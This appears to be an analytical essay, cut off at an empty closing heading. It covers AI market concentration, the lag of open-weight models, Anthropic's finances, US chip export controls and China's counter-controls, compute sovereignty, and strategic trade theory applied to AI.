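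Another investor, the venture firm a16z, got a very different ranking. In its survey, OpenAI had about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Part of the difference is that Menlo's mid-2025 shares measure usage, not spending, and include startups, while a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies. Neither survey is good evidence on who leads, but both show three American firms with most of the business.

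Many customers use models from more than one developer. In a16z's survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that companies often run Claude alongside OpenAI's models. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) shows that no single model reached more than 19% of teams on its gateway between August and November 2026, and Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average.

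Companies seem to decide task by task whether to pay for a closed model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, calls the decision "workload-specific rather than organization-specific", as quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a useful gauge of how long leads last. If leads compounded, these models would fall further behind.

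Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight model and looked back to the day when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Going by the lag on the day the weights came out, there is no steady trend:

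| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, though according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The lag is longer for hacking, at six to seven months in October according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The gap between countries is a separate measure, because not all Chinese models are open. Epoch AI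 estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

These numbers may understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant, because four months of progress adds more ability when progress is fast. Kimi K3's weights are available, but they take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running the model lists at least 64 specialised chips, so most customers have to rent it from someone who owns the hardware. The best open model that fits on one server scores noticeably lower.

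Still, a few months is a short time to lock in customers, and it is close to the period in which Anthropic earns most of its money from a model. The business looks a bit like selling a patented drug whose generic version comes out after four months, since the inventor can charge a lot until then but has to keep inventing.

### Prices and margins

Anthropic charges far more than it costs to answer its customers' requests, as we would expect in a contest between software platforms. In the first half of 2026 it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). After also paying for marketing and partner fees, it kept 66 cents.

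But serving costs leave out the research that produces the models, and 80% of revenue depends on very recent research. Anthropic has to keep replacing what it sells, whereas a software company can build a product once and sell it for years. OnlyCFO counted half of research spending as a cost of revenue (an arbitrary share, as the author admits) and got a margin of about 55%. After all operating costs, Anthropic lost $693 million in the half-year on revenue of $16.29 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Anthropic is therefore not yet earning monopoly profits, though this doesn't rule out a platform strategy, because a firm can accept thin profits now in the hope of monopoly profits later.

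High prices can also have causes other than lock-in. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's models accounted for 65% of July's spending and 30% of the tokens, at an average price per token 4.4 times that of all other models. (Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so it misses any discounts.) Since those customers could switch by editing one line of code, most of them must have thought the models were worth the price. Scarcity probably raises Anthropic's prices too. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply of compute, and a seller that can't meet demand can charge more whether or not its customers are free to leave.

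Chinese labs compete hard on price. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An analysis by research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), put the cost of the earlier Kimi K3 at about half that of Opus 4.8 and a third that of Fable 5. The gap is much larger among the cheapest models: DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs a sixteenth of Vercel's average price per token, while Anthropic's cheapest model costs about two-thirds of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a standard index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the scores and list prices come from others.

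American labs have responded with price cuts, fivefold at OpenAI in July 2026 and 20% on Anthropic's Opus in September. Output as good as GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in the three years to 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. So prices are high for the most capable models, but the price of a given level of ability falls steeply soon after better models appear.

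### Private money and state money

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. At that rate, less than $350 million of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026 would have come from governments. Anthropic may be unusual, because in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. But even if its government sales were ten times larger, they would make up less than 10% of its revenue.

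Investment is also mostly private. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, almost 19 times Anthropic's revenue for that year to September. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud firms' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Anthropic alone has signed agreements for computing power worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally that includes conditional deals. In China, a state fund of about $8 billion supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to RedMonk. Alibaba alone plans to spend more than six times that over three years. The fund is only one channel of Chinese state support, so the true ratio of private to state investment is lower.

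Governments are minor customers for AI, as the platform view predicts, but this is weak evidence for a platform contest because the same is true of most goods, including some strategic ones. For example, governments buy a small share of the world's chips, which Ding and Dafoe counted as strategic.

The government can also do a lot of damage to an AI company when it is only a minor customer. Anthropic told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February order and the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It also said the June export restrictions had led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, and warned that something similar could happen again. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such interventions have a "chilling effect" on research, and OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its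 next model. Companies routinely list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, and Reuters notes that SpaceX also warned about its relations with the government. But SpaceX was worried about a major customer, while Anthropic was worried that the government's opinion of it would affect sales to everyone else.

### Concentration or interchangeable models

In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) expected the market to become less competitive. Corrigan's argument starts from the industry's belief that bigger models are better, which makes competing expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can afford it. They also control what smaller developers need: computing power, data, access to models and ways of reaching customers. They can therefore favour their own products and effectively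 decide which newcomers survive.

The opposite prediction is that models will become interchangeable. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 (from the Chinese lab Z.ai) could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They write that the frontier labs' margins are in danger if open models remain good enough at a fraction of the price. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that differences between advanced models may narrow.

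Usage data partly support this second view. Open-weight models handled more than half of Vercel's text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. But they took only 8.6% of July's spending, even after that share had more than doubled in a month. Customers use open models for cheap work and pay for closed ones when the task is hard. Models would be interchangeable only if the hard tasks stopped getting harder or customers stopped caring about them.

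Corrigan's prediction has held up unevenly. Anthropic, which isn't one of the four incumbents, has had the most striking growth since the brief came out. Yet Google and Amazon own stakes in it, rent it computing power and sell its models. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that cloud platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar they brought in for Anthropic in 2025. The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through these platforms rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could give their own models better prices or placement.

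The market for models, then, is concentrated mostly because staying at the frontier is expensive. That expense can keep the number of competitors small without giving any of them a secure lead, though that could change. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. If the plan works, the leading lab may improve fastest, and its lead could start to compound even without network effects among customers. An early sign would be open-weight models falling steadily further behind the best closed ones.

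### Which layers look like platforms

Cloud computing fits the platform description best. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61% of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their combined share reached 67% by the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Each company's share changes slowly. Amazon lost two points in a year and Google gained two, whereas Google lost 13 points in a month on Vercel's gateway. Customers keep data and running systems in a cloud, and the largest customers sign long contracts. Anthropic, for example, must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion over the next several years whether or not it uses the capacity.

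Workplace software probably belongs in the same group, since it holds the files and workflows that kept the invented company from switching suppliers. There is less evidence for this, because suppliers don't publish how many customers leave. It is also uncertain whether consumer chatbots belong. An assistant that remembers years of conversations would be hard to give up, but people can easily use several assistants at once.

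The market for models sold through APIs mostly doesn't behave like a platform market. Customers use several models and switch between them, and no provider stays ahead for long. Providers still have some power over the businesses that build on their models. Mukkamala describes one that sharply cut a coding startup's direct access with less than five days' notice. Such a cut can be very disruptive for a small company, but it is less likely to put it out of business when other labs sell something similar.

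AI applications vary too much for a single conclusion about whether they behave like a platform market. Menlo counted at least 10 AI products with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and 50 with more than $100 million, which suggests there is plenty of room for newcomers. Some applications may still become platforms in their own niches.

Even in hardware, the biggest customers avoid depending on a single chip designer. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but its prospectus still lists reliance on TSMC's factories in Taiwan as a risk to the business.

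## Which parts of the AI supply chain a state can cut off

All four companies that design Anthropic's chips rely on TSMC to make their advanced chips, so having four suppliers wouldn't help Anthropic much if TSMC stopped production. Under the dependency logic, such a supplier can also matter to states. How much it matters depends on what customers could use instead and which government can order the supplier to stop.

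Often more than one government can cut off the same part of the supply chain. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over many products that foreign companies make with American technology. A Taiwanese chipmaker may therefore need US government permission to fill a Chinese order.

### Six layers compared

Much of the table below comes from *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, in which the research firm Rhodium Group compares China with the "G7+", its term for the G7, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan and four other countries.

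| Layer | Concentration | Substitutes | Governments with legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | G7+ firms have a monopoly on the most advanced machines | Chinese toolmakers such as Naura, except in lithography (printing the circuits) | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC has about 90% of the most advanced production | Samsung, or China's SMIC for older generations | Taiwan, United States |
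| Chip design | Nvidia leads | AMD, Google, Amazon, or Huawei in China | United States, and China over Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms have the whole market, with about 85% in South Korea | China's CXMT, still unproven | South Korea, United States |
| Cloud | Three American firms have 67% of enterprise spending | Smaller clouds, or a customer's own data centre | United States, and whichever state the building is in |
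| Models | Three American firms have about 88% of enterprise API use | Open-weight models | United States and China, but not over copies that people have already downloaded |

The argument that a state can cut off a rival that depends on it applies best to equipment, fabrication and memory. SMIC's most advanced large-scale process is called 7-nanometre (smaller numbers mean newer generations), while TSMC is already moving to 2-nanometre. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity in generations newer than 7-nanometre is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei combined.

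Memory may hold China back even more. By the same estimates, Chinese factories could make the processors for 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, or for more than 6 million if production goes very well. But each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States bans suppliers from selling to China. The Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to start mass-producing it in 2026 but hasn't yet shown that it can make enough.

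A lack of electricity won't stop China from competing with the United States in AI. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing, but China has enough generating capacity to match total American computing capacity in 2030 if it had the chips.

Models are the weakest case, since customers switch easily and nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

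Rhodium Group also looks beyond these six layers, and its wider assessment is much less favourable to the United States. It rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and in connected devices such as phones and drones, and ahead in energy. It rates the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors, cloud and applications, and slightly ahead in network equipment. It rates the two sides as level in models, although the same report puts Chinese models three to fourteen months behind American ones.

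These ratings are based on market shares, so they measure who sells the most, not necessarily who could cut off whom. They also treat the G7+ as one actor. The US government can't stop ASML's sales as easily as Nvidia's, and countries that share a monopoly can use it for coercion only while they agree.

### How a central position becomes power

Many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, *International Security*, 2019) argues that states can exploit these hubs. One of its two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A state with power over SWIFT can read the traffic to learn who is paying whom, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also have a rival's banks disconnected, which they call the chokepoint effect.

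A state needs effective legal jurisdiction over the hub, not just the hub on its territory, and Farrell and Newman add that it also needs suitable institutions at home. Rare earths illustrate the need for institutions. China had been the leading refiner for years, but it has built most of the licensing system that turns this into leverage since about 2024.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply the idea to AI. In their account, the hub is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them. They also warn that coercion drives customers away, and give satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally for decades, to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

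### How the American chip controls changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current export controls on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lists advanced computing chips and computers containing them among the items covered. The rules also restricted chipmaking equipment. The stated purpose was military. A later BIS notice says the controls restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips, or to make chips "critical for military advantage".

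The aim of US export controls had broadened by December 2024, when new rules extended them to high-bandwidth memory. The rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Delaying a rival's AI in general, including its use in hospitals and shops, makes sense mostly to a government that cares about relative gains.

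In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to manage where AI chips went worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. The rule gave 18 close allies easy access and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. The Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. That July the White House also reversed a recent ban on selling China the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker AI chips, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

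The 2025 reversals fit a different theory of how to win. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that spreading American chips was vital to keeping America's advantage, particularly in China, which has around half of the world's AI developers. His argument treats the chips as a platform, since developers who build on Nvidia's chips make them more valuable, and developers who can't buy them will build on Huawei's. It is close to David Sacks's definition of winning as market share. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) notes that Huang profits from sales to both sides. The theory was barely tested, because Washington still withheld Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell line, and Beijing barred its biggest technology companies from buying any of Nvidia's AI chips.

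Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American AI chips rented access to them abroad. A data centre in Malaysia could import the chips legally and sell computing time to a customer in Beijing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

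A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the data centre gives a company headquartered in China access to computing power above a set limit, equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A Chinese lab could still rent enough to run a copy of Kimi K3, which needs at least 64 chips, but probably not enough to train its successor.

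The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. It applies to chips already in foreign data centres. Operators already providing these services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

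Export controls have moved from restricting who owns a chip to restricting who uses it. This makes chips more like a monthly subscription to a model, which the supplier can withdraw. The controls also have a panopticon effect, in that they help the government monitor where chips go and who uses them. Exporters have to keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers, and the government learns from monthly reports who received which chips and how many.

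The US has a weak legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that selling computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, and that it had lobbied Congress for a law giving it the power to restrict such sales. The bureau now maintains that renting computing capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

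### What the controls have done so far

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to one unnamed person with knowledge of its operations. The person, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, thought Kimi K4 might be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot may still have some overseas computing power, because the bureau will consider licences case by case and the company is looking for capacity in Europe. But it has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

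Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late, but the chip rule can't be the main reason because the model was behind schedule before the rule. One source blamed American labs' defences against distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a better one. Companies built those defences to protect their products. Anyone measuring the rule's effect will have to separate it from the effect of these defences, which arrived within months of the rule.

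Earlier American controls made it harder for Chinese labs to serve customers as well as to train models. Shortly after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot publicly admitted that the model was very slow. Mint suggests that the shortage of chips also helps explain why Chinese labs publish their models' weights, since foreign companies with better hardware can then run them. If so, American controls helped create the competition from cheap open-weight models that now puts pressure on American labs' prices.

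DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap with the United States was mainly one of computing power. Founders have reasons to tell investors that the problem is one money can fix, but spending figures are consistent with his account. American AI firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Rhodium Group.

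Yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026. Chinese labs stayed close partly by renting American chips and, according to American labs, by distilling American models, so the small gap is not clear evidence that the controls failed. Nobody knows how the labs would have done without rented chips or distillation. The new rule should make this clearer. If it is enforced and the lag is still three months at the end of 2027, computing power matters less than both governments seem to believe.

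Smuggling makes enforcement harder. According to Mint, about $1 billion of banned chips entered China in the few months after April 2025. Smuggled chips are in one respect a bigger problem for Washington than chips rented abroad, because US officials can threaten the operator of a data centre in Malaysia with penalties but can do little about a server room in Shenzhen.

### China's counter-controls

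China can cut off materials that the rest of the chain needs. It accounts for 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and Rhodium Group puts its share of germanium at 79%. Germanium goes into the fibre-optic cable that connects AI chips, and a rack of these chips can need dozens of times more cable than ordinary servers. China can also withhold the rare-earth magnets used in chipmaking machines, which the Dutch and Americans can withhold.

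Beijing restricted gallium and germanium in 2023 in response to the chip controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the later restrictions. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and in April 2025 it put controls on seven rare earths. The most ambitious controls, in October 2025, would have required a Chinese licence for foreign-made products in which certain Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Washington claims much the same authority over foreign-made products under its foreign direct product rules.

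These measures worked, at least as bargaining chips. The following month China suspended the October controls and the ban on mineral sales to the United States. In return Washington delayed a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). In November 2026 Beijing extended the rare-earth pause to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January. Ordinary licensing and a ban on supplying the American military remain in force. China has also threatened countermeasures over the rule on remote access.

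This leverage will last for some time. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to develop.

### Do controls strengthen the rival?

Critics say that controls push China to build its own industry faster, and that they cost American firms revenue that would have paid for the next generation of chips.

The best evidence that China's chip industry is developing faster comes from toolmakers. In the seven quarters after mid-2024, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell by about 3% a year, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by 36% a year, according to Rhodium Group. Foreign firms still have about three quarters of the Chinese market. If the whole market followed these two rates, Chinese firms would overtake foreign ones in a little over three years. This is only an extrapolation, and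 it ignores that Naura, the most successful Chinese toolmaker, doesn't make lithography machines, which are the hardest tools to make.

The effect of US blacklisting is clearer in the case of the Chinese memory maker YMTC. After it was blacklisted in 2022, YMTC turned to local toolmakers, which now reportedly supply more than half of its equipment. By early 2026 it had 13% of the world market for flash storage. But flash storage depends less on advanced lithography than AI processors do, so Huawei and SMIC can't simply copy YMTC's approach.

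Much of this would probably have happened anyway. China was already building a memory industry in 2015, seven years before the October 2022 controls, and has since set up a $47.5 billion state fund for chips. A worldwide memory shortage has also contributed a lot to CXMT's recent boom. Rhodium Group concludes that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency however quickly other countries restrict sales, and that controls can't hold Chinese production at one level. It still favours closing the gaps in the controls to protect a lead in total computing power.

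Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to roughly zero by November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, though Beijing's own ban on purchases was part of the reason. The fall is evidence of lost sales, not of less research. Nvidia has had plenty of other customers, so losing China has probably cost it less than the fall in share suggests. The loss would hurt more if demand elsewhere weakened.

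Toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron have more to lose, because they still sell a lot to China. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing controlled machines in Chinese factories. Without spare parts and maintenance, those machines would gradually fail. Ending service would be a powerful way to cut China off, but it would also give Chinese factories their strongest reason yet to replace foreign machines.

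Both sides could be right over different periods. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable later. Similarly, losing nitrate imports to the blockade hurt Germany until its chemists found a substitute. The controls are therefore most useful if the next few years of AI matter more than the ten after that.

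### States that own little of the chain

Most countries have no ASML and no Nvidia. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a way to measure how exposed they are:

compute sovereignty = compute under national control ÷ all compute available to the country

Compute can be measured in zettaFLOPS, and one zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations per second. Suppose a country can use 2 zettaFLOPS, of which it controls 0.5 and foreign clouds control the rest. Its compute sovereignty, the share of its usable compute that it controls, is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%. For scale, Clancy and Naugle estimate that a single site, Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, has about 1.9 zettaFLOPS.

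A companion ratio makes the same comparison for each generation of frontier models. A country that built two of the eight models it can use also scores 25%.

The compute ratio can rise when a country loses compute. If foreign suppliers cut off the country in the example, it loses three quarters of its compute, but its score rises to 100%. The percentage is therefore misleading without total compute, which Clancy and Naugle track separately as a measure of national power.

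The measure also leaves out where the chips came from. A government that fills its own data centre with Nvidia chips may score well, even though it needs US permission to buy more. The measure also treats a country that rents from one foreign supplier the same as one that rents from six. Clancy and Naugle set aside efficiency improvements and the risk of compromised hardware. They call the measures notional and haven't calculated them for any real country.

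Their analogy for the model ratio is air power, in which a country that can't build its own aircraft always depends on one that can. The analogy works well for a model behind an API but badly for an open-weight model, because a downloaded copy will become outdated but doesn't need support from the country that made it to keep running.

Woodward and Rogoyski use Britain as an example of a capable country that is still dependent. They wrote in August 2026, two months after the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off British users too. Britain has strong researchers and the AI Security Institute, but no frontier lab of its own, since DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. The government has promised £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Public capacity had grown from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year. That is roughly a ninetieth of Project Rainier's capacity, if both figures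 count calculations the same way.

Building a British frontier model therefore isn't realistic, and Woodward and Rogoyski don't recommend that any dependent state build its own. They recommend being able to run models domestically, which they think would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. So that a cut-off would leave them with worse AI rather than none, important organisations should have two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and a locally stored open-weight model with enough chips to run it. They should also practise switching over.

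That advice is sensible, but the fallback has limits. It still depends on foreign chips, and the stored model would fall behind whatever attackers were using. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index, which found that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one, and that national data centres mostly shift a country's dependence to another American layer of the supply chain. They consider Britain's remaining problem mainly diplomatic and want governments to negotiate guarantees of access like those for energy supplies. They acknowledge that they are generalising from a single episode, which ended within weeks.

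### Attacks on data centres

A state can also cut off computing power by force, without legal authority over the supplier. On 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks caused outages across the region, according to press reports that Clancy and Naugle cite. A month later Iran listed Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets alongside arms manufacturers. It also threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, but did not do so.

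Iran makes no advanced chips and hosts no major cloud, so it would barely appear in a supply chain assessment like Rhodium's. But long-range drones are cheap, and data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide. National ownership doesn't protect a data centre from drones, and may make it a more attractive target. Spreading computing power over several countries would reduce the damage from any one attack, but would give more governments the legal power to switch some of it off.

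## When economic and scientific gains from AI stay within a country

Some of the value AI creates spills over from the companies that develop it to the factories, hospitals and laboratories that use it, and to rivals that copy it. Under Ding and Dafoe's infrastructure logic, these spillovers make AI strategic only if they stay mostly at home or among allies. Economists have argued since the 1980s about when countries really compete over such gains.

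### Boeing, Airbus and a subsidy of 10

Some industries are so expensive to enter that the world market can support only one profitable firm. That firm can earn far more than a normal return, so a country can gain if the firm is based there. In the 1980s James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a government can sometimes change which firm it is. This idea became the core of strategic trade theory.

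Krugman (1987) explained this with invented numbers in *Is Free Trade Passé?* Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to build a 150-seat aircraft. They would sell it only in other countries, so each home economy would gain only its own firm's profit.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing builds** | Each loses 5 | Boeing earns 100, Airbus 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | Airbus earns 100, Boeing 0 | Each earns 0 |

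Boeing has a head start and commits first. Airbus would then lose 5 by building, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100. But suppose that before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus 10 for building the plane whatever Boeing does. Airbus would now make 5 even with Boeing in the market, so it will build. Boeing would lose money by building too, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, including the 10 from European taxpayers. Europe therefore gains 100, and America loses the 100 that Boeing would have earned.

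The result depends heavily on the numbers, as shown in the slides that Pearson (2015) published for a later Krugman textbook. If Boeing has lower costs and would make 5 even in competition with Airbus, it builds despite the subsidy to Airbus. Airbus then makes 5, including the subsidy, so Europe has paid 10 to get 5.

The subsidy can also fail if the other government retaliates. If America offers Boeing 10 as well, both firms build the plane and each makes 5 after its subsidy. Each government has paid 10, so America and Europe are each 5 worse off than if nobody had built the plane. Krugman saw something like this in European telecommunications equipment, where each country bought from its own firms and none of the firms grew large enough to produce cheaply.

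### Which parts of AI resemble the aircraft

Advanced chipmaking equipment is the closest match, since ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines and a second firm might never recover its costs. Frontier models are also expensive to develop, but several labs in two countries already make them. Krugman notes that when a market has room for four or five firms, competition removes most of the excess profit. A subsidy then goes largely to foreign customers as lower prices. China's state fund for AI labs may already be subsidizing foreign users, since an American programmer who downloads a model from Moonshot or DeepSeek gets part of what the fund paid for.

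The aircraft example also leaves out domestic customers to simplify the arithmetic. Leaving them out would be a serious mistake with AI, because users may gain much more than the labs do. A country could lose the contest to host the leading lab and still do well by using that lab's products.

Knowledge spillovers are a separate reason to support an industry, since firms neglect benefits that go to others. Krugman argued that spillovers put countries in conflict only if the knowledge spreads within a country but not between countries. Knowledge often crosses borders, since engineers can take apart a foreign product as easily as a domestic one. He thought the knowledge most likely to stay within a country was the kind people pass on in person, as in Silicon Valley.

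AI knowledge spreads in both ways. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' lead. Chinese labs learn from American models' answers, from published research and from seeing which efficiency gains work. They can also buy similar training data more cheaply, and some ideas get out at San Francisco house parties. If the estimate is about right, these spillovers halve the delay China would otherwise have. The 13 or 14 months is necessarily a guess, since nobody has observed Chinese labs working without an American lead to follow.

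Governments trying to encourage spillovers don't know how large they are. In 1987 Krugman wrote that a dollar of semiconductor research might bring others ten cents of benefits or ten dollars. Supporting one industry also takes engineers and money from other industries, where they might have produced larger spillovers. He concluded that free trade was no longer provably best but was still a good rule of thumb, partly because lobbyists would capture any more complicated policy.

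### Living standards and national power

In *Competitiveness*, Krugman (1994) later attacked the premise that countries compete economically. President Clinton had compared each nation to a big corporation in a global marketplace. Krugman replied that Coca-Cola and Pepsi are rivals because they sell almost nothing to each other, whereas the big economies are each other's best customers. When one grows, the others get a larger market and better imports.

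He tested this with American data. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer, they would have to sell their exports ever more cheaply, and their purchasing power would grow more slowly than their output. From 1973 to 1990, output per hour grew by 0.73% a year and purchasing power per hour by 0.65%. Both had grown by almost 1.9% a year from 1959 to 1973. So nearly all of the slowdown came from slower productivity growth at home. By the same reasoning, if AI makes American workers 3% more productive, their standard of living rises by about 3% however much Chinese productivity grows.

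The Washington think tank ITIF (2011) called this complacent. It argued that a country which denies being in a race will lose it, and pointed out that the United States had come last of 40 countries and regions in ITIF's own ranking of progress in innovation. But that ranking doesn't refute Krugman's argument, because a country can come last in it and get richer. ITIF also mentions lost factory jobs, which are a better reply to Krugman for the people and towns affected.

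However, Krugman conceded that countries are rivals for status and power, and that those that grow faster rise in rank. Suppose two economies are each worth $20 trillion, and AI adds 10% to one and 20% to the other. Both are better off, but if they spend the same share of income on their armed forces, the second can outspend the first by 9%. Shared growth can therefore still produce relative gains, which matter most between governments that think they might fight.

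### Leading an industry or spreading a technology

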